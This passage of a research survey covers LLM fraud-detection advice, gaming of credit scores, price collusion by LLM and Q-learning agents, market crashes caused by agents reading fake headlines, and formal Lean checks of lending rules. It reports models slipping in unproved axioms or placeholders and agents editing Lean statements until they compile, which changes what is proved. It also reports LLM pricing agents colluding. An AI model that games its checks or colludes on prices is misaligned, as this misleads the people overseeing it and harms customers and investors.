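Potential victims can use models too. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared the investment advice of seven models with that of 1,201 American adults. Of the 12 investments, three were ordinary and low-risk, such as an index fund of large US companies, three were legitimate but riskier, and six were fraudulent. Each model advised on every investment 40 times, making 3,360 conversations in total, while each person advised on one investment. Half the conversations began with a neutral question and half with an investor who was already enthusiastic. Most continued with two more messages that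 put pressure on the adviser.

In their first replies, the models never recommended a fraudulent investment. People recommended one 13% of the time after a neutral question and 14% after an enthusiastic one. The models' warnings averaged 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 5 and were very slightly stronger when the investor was enthusiastic.

People were also more likely than the models to drop a warning under pressure. Between 16% and 26% of those who had first warned the investor said they no longer did so after the next message, depending on the type of fraud and how the conversation began. For the models, the range was 0% to 8%. Among the models, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.3 points after the first push, while Claude's and Gemini's became slightly stronger.

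Part of the models' success came from general caution, since an adviser who never recommended any investment would never recommend a fraudulent one. The models recommended the low-risk investments only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for people. However, the models gave almost no warnings about those investments, so they were not warning against everything.

Two of the frauds promised returns that simple multiplication shows are impossible for a legitimate investment, such as 15% a month. At that rate, $10,000 would grow to about $53,500 in a year and $192 billion in ten years. But most models gave equally strong warnings about frauds with a suspicious structure, which required no calculation to detect, so they may have recognized familiar kinds of scam without doing any mathematics. Their warnings were noticeably weaker only when nothing was obviously impossible and the adviser had to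 notice that the pattern of returns was implausible.

The comparison has other limits. The participants were members of the public, so the results do not show that models outperform professional advisers. The frauds followed textbook patterns, and real ones are often less obvious. A language model graded the models' replies, while the main figures on how many people dropped their warnings came from the participants' own reports. When the same grader was applied to what people had written, it found fewer dropped warnings, about 4% to 12% after an enthusiastic opening. Instructions from the company that deploys a model also affect its warnings. When Powdthavee told the models to maximize user satisfaction, every reply still contained a warning, but a weaker one.

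Powdthavee did not test whether investors would follow the advice, and many victims may never ask for it. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. Some people like them might still ask a chatbot whether an investment is good. Powdthavee cites a survey in which 19% of retail investors across 13 countries used AI tools to choose or change their investments.

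## Manipulating markets and scoring systems: theory and simulations

People use "algorithmic manipulation" to mean two things. One is gaming an algorithm, as when a loan applicant changes a figure to pass an automated credit check. The other is when a program distorts a market, which its owners may neither intend nor notice.

### Gaming a score

Strategic gaming means changing what a scoring system sees in order to get a better decision, without changing the thing the score is supposed to reflect. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game between two players. The "Jury" designs a rule for sorting people, such as a formula for approving loans. The "Contestant" knows the rule and can change their data before the Jury sees it. A contestant whose true data are x submits whichever x′ gives the largest value of

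f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is what the resulting decision is worth to the contestant, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. The Jury wants decisions that are right for the original x.

Suppose a lender gives two points for every $100 of monthly income, subtracts one point for each percent of the credit card limit in use, and approves anyone with at least 40 points. An applicant who earns $4,000 a month and has used 50% of the limit scores 30 points. Approval is worth $400 to the applicant, who can borrow elsewhere to lower the card balance for the week of the application, at a cost of $20 per percentage point.

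| Change | Score | Value of decision | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Card use down to 40% for a week | 40 | $400 | $200 | $200 |
| Card use down to 30% for a week | 50 | $400 | $400 | $0 |
| Earn $500 a month more | 40 | $400 | $1,500 | −$1,100 |

The applicant does best by lowering card use to 40%. A week later the balance goes back up, and the applicant is no more likely to repay the lender than before.

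The lender can respond by raising the cutoff from 40 to 60. Nobody will spend more than $400 on an approval worth $400, so nobody will buy more than 20 points, and only applicants with honest scores above 40 will find it worthwhile to reach the new cutoff. The decisions are right again, but an applicant with an honest score of 45 must now spend $300 on an approval that used to be free. An equally good applicant who has never heard of the trick gets rejected. Proving that the lender's software applies its formula correctly would not help, since the formula already works as written.

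Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to design a nearly optimal rule when the costs of changing data have a fairly simple structure. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) cites their proof that finding the best rule is computationally intractable in general. It adds that no efficient method can always find even a rule that small adjustments would not improve, unless two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different are the same. The lender therefore faces a much harder mathematical problem than the applicant in the example, who needed only subtraction.

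Even an applicant who doesn't know the formula may not need much mathematics. If the lender's website offers an eligibility check, the applicant can enter a card use of 50%, then 25%, then 37%, halving the remaining range each time. Seven tries are enough to find the lender's cutoff to the nearest percentage point. For a formula with dozens of inputs, a model that can write and run statistical code might help, but it would need data on past decisions, and most applicants have seen only their own.

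A model could also make gaming cheaper. If it halved the cost in the example to $10 a point, applicants could afford 40 points, and the lender would have to raise the cutoff to 80. Rewriting a cover letter or personal statement with a model takes almost no effort, so employers may soon learn very little from a score that depends on polished writing. That effect comes from the model's fluency, so even a model that couldn't do algebra would produce it.

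### How to measure collusion

Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing or trading programs keep prices away from the competitive level without an agreement between their owners. In a typical simulation, all firms set their prices at the same time in each round. The competitive price is the one at which no firm could earn more in that round by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is the one a single owner of all the firms would choose.

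Researchers place the observed profit between these two levels with an index:

(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit index of 0 means that firms earn what they would under competition, and 1 means that they earn as much as a monopolist. In one experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), the average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. The index is therefore (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29), or about 0.43.

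High prices are hard to sustain because each firm is tempted to undercut the others. In the four-firm market described in Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), each firm earns 0.20 per round when all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05. If one firm cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and each of the others earns only 0.08. A firm that cared only about the current round would always cut its price. Firms that expect rivals to retaliate may decide that a price war would cost them more than they would gain from the cut.

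### Language models that set prices

Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 run competing firms for 300 rounds. Each copy received the prices, its own sales and its own profits from the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a program. The two copies could communicate only through their prices.

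Prices rose well above the competitive level, and the wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, with another version that mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. When the researchers questioned copies given the first wording, their answers also stated that lower prices sell more. The hint therefore gave the model no new information, but it seems to have changed the model's focus.

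To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers rewound the simulation to an early round and replaced a copy's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. On average, its next price rose by about 5% of the gap between the monopoly price and the cost of production. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount. The effect is modest, but the experiment is better evidence than the model's own explanations would be, because it shows that changing the notes changed the price.

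Instructions that should weaken collusion may not work. A firm that wants profits sooner should be less deterred by retaliation, because retaliation comes after the gain from undercutting. Yet when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profits were preferable to later ones, the average price hardly changed (1.685, compared with 1.689 without that instruction), and price wars came up more often in its output. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which forbidding collusion in the instructions did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

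Lee tested a market of four firms with four models, each the cheapest from a different company and set to reason as little as its settings allowed. Every combination of models played 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price in this market was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Models running the four firms | Average price | Profit index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
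| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

GPT's index was negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left. The firms earned less than they would have under competition, while the remaining customers paid more than a monopolist would have charged. A regulator who looked only at profits would miss the overpricing.

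### Trading programs that learn by trial and error

The best-known study of collusion in financial markets, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), simulated traders that learn by Q-learning and did not use language models. A Q-learning program can't read the news or solve an equation. It keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest value, sometimes tries a random one, and updates the table according to the profit.

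In each round, two of these programs learn the true value of an asset and decide how much to trade. Other traders buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders. Colluding here means trading more cautiously than competing traders would. Suppose an asset is worth $10 more than its starting price, and every unit the two programs order raises the price by $1. Under competition, each orders 3.33 units and earns $11.11. If both order only 2.5 units, each earns $12.50. But a program that orders 3.75 units while the other orders 2.5 earns $14.06, so each has the same temptation to cheat as shops that collude on prices.

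Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market. In markets with little random trading, the index averaged about 0.75. The programs traded cautiously as long as the last price had moved only moderately. When the researchers pushed the price further than usual, both programs traded aggressively for about two rounds and then became cautious again, as if punishing a cheat. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the index fell to zero, which is strong evidence that this pattern of punishment kept profits up.

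Collusion also appeared in markets with so much random trading that the programs could not have detected a cheat. It arose there from a fault in how the programs learn. When a bold trade loses money through bad luck, it gets a low value in the table, and the program stops trying it, so the value is never corrected. When a bold trade succeeds through good luck, it gets a high value, but the program repeats the trade and the later results soon correct the value. Over time the programs become too cautious, which happens to raise both programs' profits. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

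Although the index was 0.75, the programs' profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel in this market would earn only slightly more than competing traders. In Lee's market, the same index would mean that profits had more than doubled. Cautious trading also leaves prices further from what assets are worth, which harms other investors in a way the index doesn't measure.

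The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second, 50 billion would take almost 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms often train such programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. Language models avoid this delay because they are already trained. In Lee's experiment, most of the markets that settled did so within about 30 rounds.

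### When many traders use one model

Trading programs can also distort a market by making the same mistake at once. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that markets could crash suddenly if several systems misread the same news in the same way. The programs' owners would be relying on them too much, though someone else could deliberately exploit that over-reliance.

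Suppose 400 traders each have a 5% chance of misreading an announcement and selling. If their errors are independent, about 20 will sell, and there is almost no chance that more than 50 will. If all 400 rely on the same output from one model with a 5% error rate, usually nobody sells, but one time in 20 they all do. The average number of sellers is 20 in both cases, but only the shared model creates a real risk of a crash.

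Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. It also cites work by Ross and colleagues in which language models that read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together. In that work, more capable models behaved more alike. If that holds generally, better models could make fewer individual errors, and shared errors could make up a larger proportion of those that remain.

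Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents based on language models. None of the papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven of the designs came with public code, and none of that code limited losses or the size of a holding independently of the model. These are research prototypes, and a company that builds on one may add its own limits, but the most popular has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

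The researchers then gave three current models a holding of 300 shares and an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company's accounts. DeepSeek's and Google's models sold every time and OpenAI's sold 77% of the time, nearly always the entire holding. The researchers also tested the models on real hoaxes. One was a false 2013 report of an attack on the White House, which named Barack Obama. Google's model sold in only 28% of cases after this report and often identified it as a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", the model sold in 96% of cases. Apparently, it had memorised the incident but had not become any better at judging such claims.

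Wang and Saxena put up to 800 such agents into a simulated market for a single stock. With 100 agents running on DeepSeek, the fake headline caused a fall of at least 5% in only 2% of runs. This rose to 92% of runs with 200 agents and all runs with 300. The speed of the sales mattered more than their number. In a separate test, a seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes and the price fell by 2.6%. When 400 agents that together held the same number of shares read the headline, they sold within about four minutes and the price fell by almost 10%.

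Agents could also worsen a crash they did not start. A large sale lowered the price by 9.2% on its own and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents in the market. Agents running on OpenAI's model made no difference, because they never sold merely in response to a falling price.

Two simple rules outside the model together removed nearly all of the agents' effect. One froze trading automatically after a sharp fall, and the other stopped any agent from trading once it had lost 3%. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls far enough, made the damage much worse because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. The pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started after the fake headline, because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and the agents sold slowly enough that the average fell too.

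These numbers depend heavily on the setup. All the agents in a run used one model and held one thinly traded stock, and each had a 93% chance of seeing the headline. The results don't show that 300 agents could bring down the share price of a large company. But it seems likely that in other markets too, a crash can go from rare to nearly certain as more traders come to share a model.

Someone could profit from such a crash by borrowing shares and selling them, posting the headline, and then buying the shares back at the lower price. The headline would have to be plausible, but the scheme would require no mathematics.

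### From simulations to real markets

The pricing experiments are simpler than real markets because buyers follow a fixed formula, each firm sells one product, and no new competitor can enter, however high prices rise. When Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand and gave one firm a better product, prices still stayed above the competitive level. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one exact formula, but their market had only two firms.

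In Lee's experiment, competition returned when each of the four firms used a different model, but mixed markets as a whole were not significantly less collusive than markets with one model. Two Gemini firms and two Claude firms together reached an index of 0.92, higher than either model reached alone. The effect of mixing models therefore depends on which models firms choose, and a market with three popular suppliers could be either competitive or collusive.

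A small change in the wording of its instructions moved GPT-4 from moderately high prices to nearly monopoly profits, so no single index can describe how a model behaves in general. A firm could exploit this sensitivity by testing several innocent-looking instructions in a simulation and keeping whichever led to the highest prices. An investigator who read the chosen instruction would find nothing wrong with it.

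Mathematical skill explains little of this, though some competence is probably necessary. When Fish and colleagues first tested five models with no competitor, only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price. They also cite Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), who found that managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills preferred to undercut.

But Q-learning programs collude without any mathematical knowledge, and in noisy markets they do so because they learn badly. Lee's four models were all cheap and used minimal reasoning, yet their indexes ranged from −0.15 to 0.79. The index of 0.43 worked out earlier came from GPT-5.2, which is far better at mathematics than GPT-4, with the same wording that had led GPT-4 to near-monopoly profits. The researchers had also updated the system that stores the model's notes, so the comparison is not clean,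 but it does not support the idea that more skill leads to more collusion.

Models with better mathematical skills could even set lower prices. In four of Lee's 20 runs with Gemini alone, all the firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00, far above the monopoly level, and described this as a stable arrangement that none had reason to leave. Each earned about 0.034 per round. By Lee's demand formula, a firm that cut its price to 2.05 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.46, more than 13 times as much. The models did not have the formula, but trying a few lower prices would have revealed the gain.

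Evidence from real markets suggests that pricing software can raise prices, although most of the evidence concerns older programs. Lee cites a study of German gas stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). Where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did, as one would expect if the programs were responding to each other. Fish and colleagues cite a finding that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but such firms may differ from others in many ways. Companies including Delta and Alibaba have begun to use generative AI in pricing, so direct evidence on language models may come soon.

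Regulators have so far said more about possible risks than about cases they have found. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown, and that Democrats on a US House committee sent the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 13 questions about AI trading agents in June. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who told companies in May that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

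The legal position is awkward because antitrust law generally requires an agreement. In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) similarly objects to Dou and colleagues' use of the word "collusion" and asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. The objection to the word is fair, and whether there was an agreement may decide whether a firm has broken the law, but customers pay the higher price with or without one.

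The clearest recorded cases of market manipulation involve lying. According to the SEC, a fake press release in 2000 cut the market value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena tested three models on the same release, and all three sold their entire holding.

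## Computer-checked proofs in teaching and in automated decisions

When the proof assistant Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions. But Lean cannot check whether that statement is what its user meant, and people who forget this may trust a checked proof too much. Similarly, a trading program can follow its rules perfectly and still lose money on a fake press release.

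### A correct proof of a bad lending rule

Suppose a lender wants to approve only applicants whose debt divided by income is at most 0.4. An engineer, or a model, writes the rule in Lean and proves that every approved applicant meets the limit:

```
def approved (debt income : Rat) : Prop :=
  debt / income ≤ 0.4

theorem ratio_ok (debt income : Rat)
    (h : approved debt income) : debt / income ≤ 0.4 :=
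  h
```

The first two lines define approval, with debt and income as rational numbers (fractions). The theorem is that an approved applicant has a debt-to-income ratio of at most 0.4. The definition of approval already contains this limit, so the proof is just the letter h, the name given to the assumption that the applicant was approved. Real approval software might have thousands of lines and need a much longer proof, but the theorem could look the same.

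Now someone with debts of $50,000 and no income applies. On paper, 50,000 divided by 0 has no value. Lean's library defines it as 0, because a function in Lean has to return something for every input. Mathematicians can work safely with this convention, since the theorems that need a nonzero divisor include that as a condition. The lender's rule has no such condition, so the applicant's ratio is 0, which is below 0.4. Lean will even confirm the approval:

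```
example : approved 50000 0 := by norm_num [approved]
```

The proof of the original theorem is still correct, and the theorem holds for this applicant too. But the rule has failed, because the lender meant the ratio to measure whether people can afford their debts. The rule fails again, this time under ordinary arithmetic, for a self-employed applicant who lost $10,000 last year. Dividing $50,000 by −$10,000 gives −5, which is below 0.4.

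The lender can repair the rule by multiplying instead of dividing and by requiring some income:

```
def approved (debt income : Rat) : Prop :=
  0 < income ∧ debt ≤ 0.4 * income

theorem no_income (debt : Rat) : ¬ approved debt 0 := by
  simp [approved]
```

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The new theorem states that nobody without income gets approval, whatever their debt.

| Debt | Income | Debt / income in Lean | First rule | Repaired rule |
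|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $40,000 | 0.3 | Approve | Approve |
| $20,000 | $40,000 | 0.5 | Reject | Reject |
| $50,000 | $0 | 0 | Approve | Reject |
| $50,000 | −$10,000 | −5 | Approve | Reject |

Multiplying alone would reject the last two applicants. The extra condition matters only for someone with no debt and no income, who would otherwise pass because 0 is at most 0. The lender has to decide whether to lend to that person, since this can't be settled in Lean.

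The second theorem is more useful than the first because it tests the rule on a case where the lender already knows the right answer. Checking the first proof again would not have helped, because the fault is in the definition. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, quote Kevin Buzzard's reply to people who worry about computer errors: "you can choose your level of paranoia". A worried lender can, for example, run the check again on a different machine, but the rule would still approve the applicant with no income.

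Even the repaired rule works only if applicants report their finances honestly. An applicant who invents an income or moves a debt somewhere the lender doesn't check will still pass.

### Other routes to false assurance

Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous than a missing condition, because they allow Lean to prove any statement. Suppose the lender's policy requires approval for everyone in a hardship program and forbids it for anyone with a ratio above 0.4. If the engineer enters both rules as assumptions, along with an applicant in the program whose ratio is 0.6, that applicant is both approved and not approved. Since the applicant is approved, the statement "this applicant is approved or every loan is safe" is true. But the applicant is also not approved, so the second half of the statement must be true, and Lean would accept this as a proof that every loan is safe.

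An engineer can check for contradictory assumptions by asking Lean to prove something plainly false from them. A successful proof shows that the assumptions contradict each other, but a contradiction may still be there if Lean fails, so it is better to find a single realistic case that satisfies every assumption.

A simpler way to cheat, deliberately or not, is to add an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most of Mathlib rests on three standard axioms, but anyone can add another in a single line, including a model that has failed to prove what its user asked for. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets a file compile with a proof missing. Lean warns about `sorry` and can list every axiom behind a theorem, so this kind of cheating is easy to catch if somebody looks.

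Mistranslated definitions and statements are harder to catch. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a theorem about maximum values, which in everyday terms says that a road that includes both its end points has a highest point. One version omits the condition that the road has any points, which makes the statement false. It can't be proved, but adding it as an assumption would create a contradiction. Another version swaps the order of two phrases, so "some point is at least as high as every point" becomes "for every point, some point is at least as high", which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Current translation systems accept all three versions as valid.

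*Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that its first author checked seven completed formalizations by hand and found three flawed. One had a placeholder inside its central definition, one proved only half of an "if and only if" statement, and one made the quantity it was supposed to measure trivial. Seven is too few to estimate the error rate reliably, but larger studies exist.

### How often models mistranslate

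Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had models translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two other models, acting as judges, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. (One of the judges was GPT-5.2, which also did some of the translating.)

An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Lean's library and test its drafts, produced 198 translations that compiled. The judges accepted 131 of them. Human reviewers examined the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so at least 27% of the translations that compiled meant something different from the textbook.

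One of the 54 had the same problem as the lender. The textbook statement concerned a set of matrices in which every matrix has an inverse. If a matrix has no inverse, Mathlib defines its inverse as the zero matrix, just as it defines division by zero as zero. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore met every condition in the Lean version but made the conclusion false. One of the judges and one of the three human reviewers gave this translation 10 out of 10.

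Lean's error messages contributed to the problem, because an agent that keeps editing until the errors disappear will sometimes change the meaning of the translation. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which the judges accepted 45. When it could see the error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. Feedback therefore produced many more good translations, but it also raised the number that compiled and were rejected by the judges from 9 to 76.

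Newer models make far fewer mistakes. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, produced translations that compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of these, but a review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found the translation at fault in only four cases, or about 1% of all the translations that compiled. The true rate could be higher, since nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted and Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. The two translating models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

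As translations improve, automatic judges become less useful. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of bad translations but also 10% of good ones. If 30 translations in 100 are bad, it will reject 27 of those and 7 good ones, so 79% of its rejections will be right. If only 1 in 100 is bad, about 8% of its rejections will be right, and a person who has to check every rejection may soon stop checking.

Another test can detect wrong Lean statements without a judge. If a problem has exactly one answer, and Lean accepts a proof that the answer is 5 and another that it is 7, the Lean statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports that a test of this kind on 626 problems flagged 1.8% of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol had written. The true error rate is probably higher, because the test misses any mistranslation that leaves only one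 provable answer. In a larger collection of flagged statements, two judge models had called 17 faithful, but both reversed all 17 verdicts when told that Lean had accepted proofs of two different answers.

People make these mistakes too, at least in difficult mathematics. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote Lean statements by hand for the main theorems of 50 recent papers in a leading journal, and reviewed every one. They then had AI models audit the statements, which found mistakes in 11. For seven other papers, the audit found that the published theorem itself was missing a condition, usually a trivial one, without which it is false. Browning and colleagues add that Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 Lean statements, has had 511 corrections for mistranslation, though some statements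 may have been corrected more than once.

A good model would probably translate the sentences of a lending policy correctly, because such a policy is much simpler than a theorem from the *Annals*. But policies rarely define their terms as carefully as textbooks do. In the lending example, the translation was word for word, and the error came from something the lender had not stated.

### Checking the statement before the proof

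*LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns mathematical papers into Lean projects, with several safeguards against changes of meaning. The system first records which passage of the paper each Lean statement should express, then drafts the statements with placeholders for the proofs. Before any proving starts, a language model in a fresh session checks the drafts against the paper for missing conditions, changes in the order of phrases such as "for every" and "there is", and conclusions weaker than the original. This model can send a draft back.

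Once the statements have passed, the proving agent can no longer edit them, so if it gets stuck on a hard theorem, it can't swap in an easier one. At the end, the whole project has to compile, and a scan checks for leftover placeholders and unapproved axioms.

The scan and the ban on editing are reliable because ordinary software can enforce them. The comparison with the paper is less reliable because it depends on a single model's judgment, with no human involved. In *Sage* (2026), a similar automatic check agreed with the majority of three human experts on 71% of 45 deliberately difficult cases. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) reports about 92% accuracy for LeanTrail, a tool that identifies which of a paper's statements a Lean project has proved. A reviewing model might also approve the lender's first rule, because the English and the Lean match. To catch the problem, it would have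 to take into account how Lean divides by zero and check the case of an applicant with no income.

Tanswell and Berg doubt that greater accuracy can ever settle the question, because nobody can be sure that a model uses the same concepts as human mathematicians. This is a serious objection to trusting a proof in ordinary language that only a model has read. The objection is weaker for a short Lean definition, which a person can read and test on examples.

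Garg builds this human check into EconCSLib. Each project collects the paper's definitions and theorem statements in one short file, even if the proofs run to more than 100,000 lines. A dashboard records which translations someone has checked, and a language model also reviews the translations. Garg's main caveat is that Lean cannot do this check. The library is for researchers who don't know Lean, but checking a translation properly requires someone who does, and Garg acknowledges that a lack of such people limits this step. No one has validated much of the library's shared code by hand, either. Lean checks the proofs in that code, so a clumsy proof would do no harm, but a wrong definition could change the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

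### Products and proposals in finance

The clearest example of a product in use is Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for writing rules about who may see or change what in a computer system. It controls access and does not make financial decisions. According to *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026), Amazon modeled the core of Cedar in Lean and proved, for example, that a rule forbidding access always overrides one that permits it. This guarantee about the language is valuable, but it does not show that a company using Cedar has forbidden access to the right people.

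Rashie proposes a more ambitious system for banks and brokers that let AI agents trade or make loans. Compliance staff would write their policies in English, and a model would translate them into Lean. Whenever an agent attempted an action, a gateway would use Lean to prove that the policies allowed it, and would block the action if the proof failed.

One of Rashie's sample policies forbids trades that exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. With $2 million available, Lean would approve a trade of $190,000 and block one of $250,000. But the policy's wording could apply to each trade separately or to all the day's trades together. If the model applied the limit to each trade and measured capital at the start of the day, an agent could make ten trades of $190,000, each with a correct proof, and commit 95% of that capital.

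Rashie's claim that firms could become "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations" is far too strong. In the same paper, Rashie calls the translation step the system's main weakness and warns that an attacker could trick the model into treating a forbidden action as permitted. Rashie suggests a fixed table linking each financial term to one Lean symbol, and a first stage in which the system only records its verdicts so that staff can compare them with human reviews. These precautions are sensible, but the plan is still a proposal, and Rashie reports no trial at a bank or broker.

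The claim about speed is also uncertain. Rashie expects each check to take microseconds, because in Amazon's tests the Lean model of Cedar handled an access request in about 5 microseconds. Running a fixed program on one request is easier than finding a proof, so checks against complicated financial rules could take much longer.

Rashie would also turn failed proofs into the explanations that US lenders have to give rejected borrowers. An applicant might learn, for instance, that the rule required a debt-to-income ratio below 0.43. Such notices could help people challenge wrong rejections. They would not reveal the error in the lending example, because applicants would not challenge a wrong approval.

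Rashie also describes research that formalizes the pricing and fees of automated cryptocurrency exchanges in Lean. Whether such a proof could prevent a theft like the one from Balancer depends on how closely the formal version follows the code. If the proof uses exact fractions and the program rounds them, the proof doesn't cover the rounding.

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check the plans that AI agents follow. It represents a plan as a series of steps, each with a list of what it needs and what it should produce. Lean then checks that earlier steps provide what each step needs. For a loan, it could detect that a step uses the applicant's income before any step has looked it up. The guarantee assumes that the model carries out each step as specified, so Lean would not detect a misread payslip. In tests on software repairs and questions about research papers,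 plans that passed the check did about 12% better on average than plans that failed it. This suggests that the check finds real faults, though passing it doesn't guarantee that the agent's answers are correct.

### Lean in the classroom

Students who write a proof in Lean find out within seconds whether it works, instead of waiting the week it might take to get a paper proof back. *Proof Assistants for Teaching* (Tran Minh, Gonnord and Narboux, 2025) describes several university courses that take advantage of this. Jeremy Avigad and colleagues taught ordinary mathematical writing, symbolic logic and Lean as three separate languages, using the last two to support the first. Heather Macbeth's first-year course at Fordham University presents each proof in ordinary language and then in Lean. There are also games, such as the Natural Number Game by Buzzard and Jon Eugster, in which players build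 up arithmetic from almost nothing and have to prove that a + b equals b + a before they can use it.

Learning a proof assistant's syntax takes effort that students could have put into the mathematics. *LeanTutor* (2026) cites Buzzard, Avigad and others, who observed that students struggle with the syntax of most proof assistants. AI can remove that difficulty, but it may also do the exercise for them. Bottoni, Cattaneo and Saçıkara turned off GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests the next line of code, when they taught volunteers at the University of Zurich, because it made some exercises too easy (*Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2025).

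### Whether students learn to prove on paper

Most mathematics students will have to write proofs that people read, so practice with a proof assistant should be judged mainly by whether it helps them on paper. The evidence is thin and rather discouraging. *ProofBuddy* (2023) describes a course that used the proof assistant Coq. Afterwards, students could prove theorems in Coq but were not significantly better at proofs on paper. Böhne and Kreitz tried to improve students' paper proofs by having them add comments in ordinary language to their formal proofs. *ProofBuddy* calls the improvement minimal, while Tran Minh and colleagues call it clear progress on some of the difficulties.

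The most encouraging result for Lean comes from Thoma and Iannone (2022), who found that first-year students who had used it tended to use mathematical notation more accurately and to break proofs into smaller goals. But the sample was small, and the students had chosen to use Lean, so they may have been stronger to begin with.

*The Educational Proof Assistant Waterproof in an Introductory Proof Course* (Otte, Bos and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with a comparison group. Waterproof runs on Rocq (formerly Coq) and has students write proofs in a restricted form of English. Two of the seven groups in a course at Utrecht University offered it. Of the 80 students in the study, 16 completed at least five Waterproof exercises and 46 were in groups that did not offer it.

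On a paper quiz in the second week, the 16 active users laid out their reasoning more explicitly. For example, when a proof had several cases, they announced a case 4.3 times on average, compared with 2.8 in the groups without Waterproof. One of them later wrote a final exam proof in Dutch that clearly followed Waterproof's English phrasing. So some habits do carry over to paper. But Otte and colleagues found no significant effect on quiz grades, and very few students kept using the program after the third week. Students had again chosen whether to use it, and two of the researchers taught the two groups that offered it.

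### Tutors that translate students' proofs

Newer tutors let students write proofs in ordinary language and use a model to write the Lean code. The most detailed study, *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), tested a tutor of the same name with 23 students from a linear algebra course at the University of California, Berkeley. A student types or photographs a proof, and models translate each step into Lean and try to prove it. The student then sees which steps passed and a plain-language version of how the system interpreted each step.

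LeanSide accepted only one of the wrong steps that it translated faithfully, but it rejected 15 of the 56 fully correct proofs, usually because it wrongly reported an error. Students often recognized these false alarms. Of their revisions, 52 led to progress, while 25 did not help or sent them in the wrong direction.

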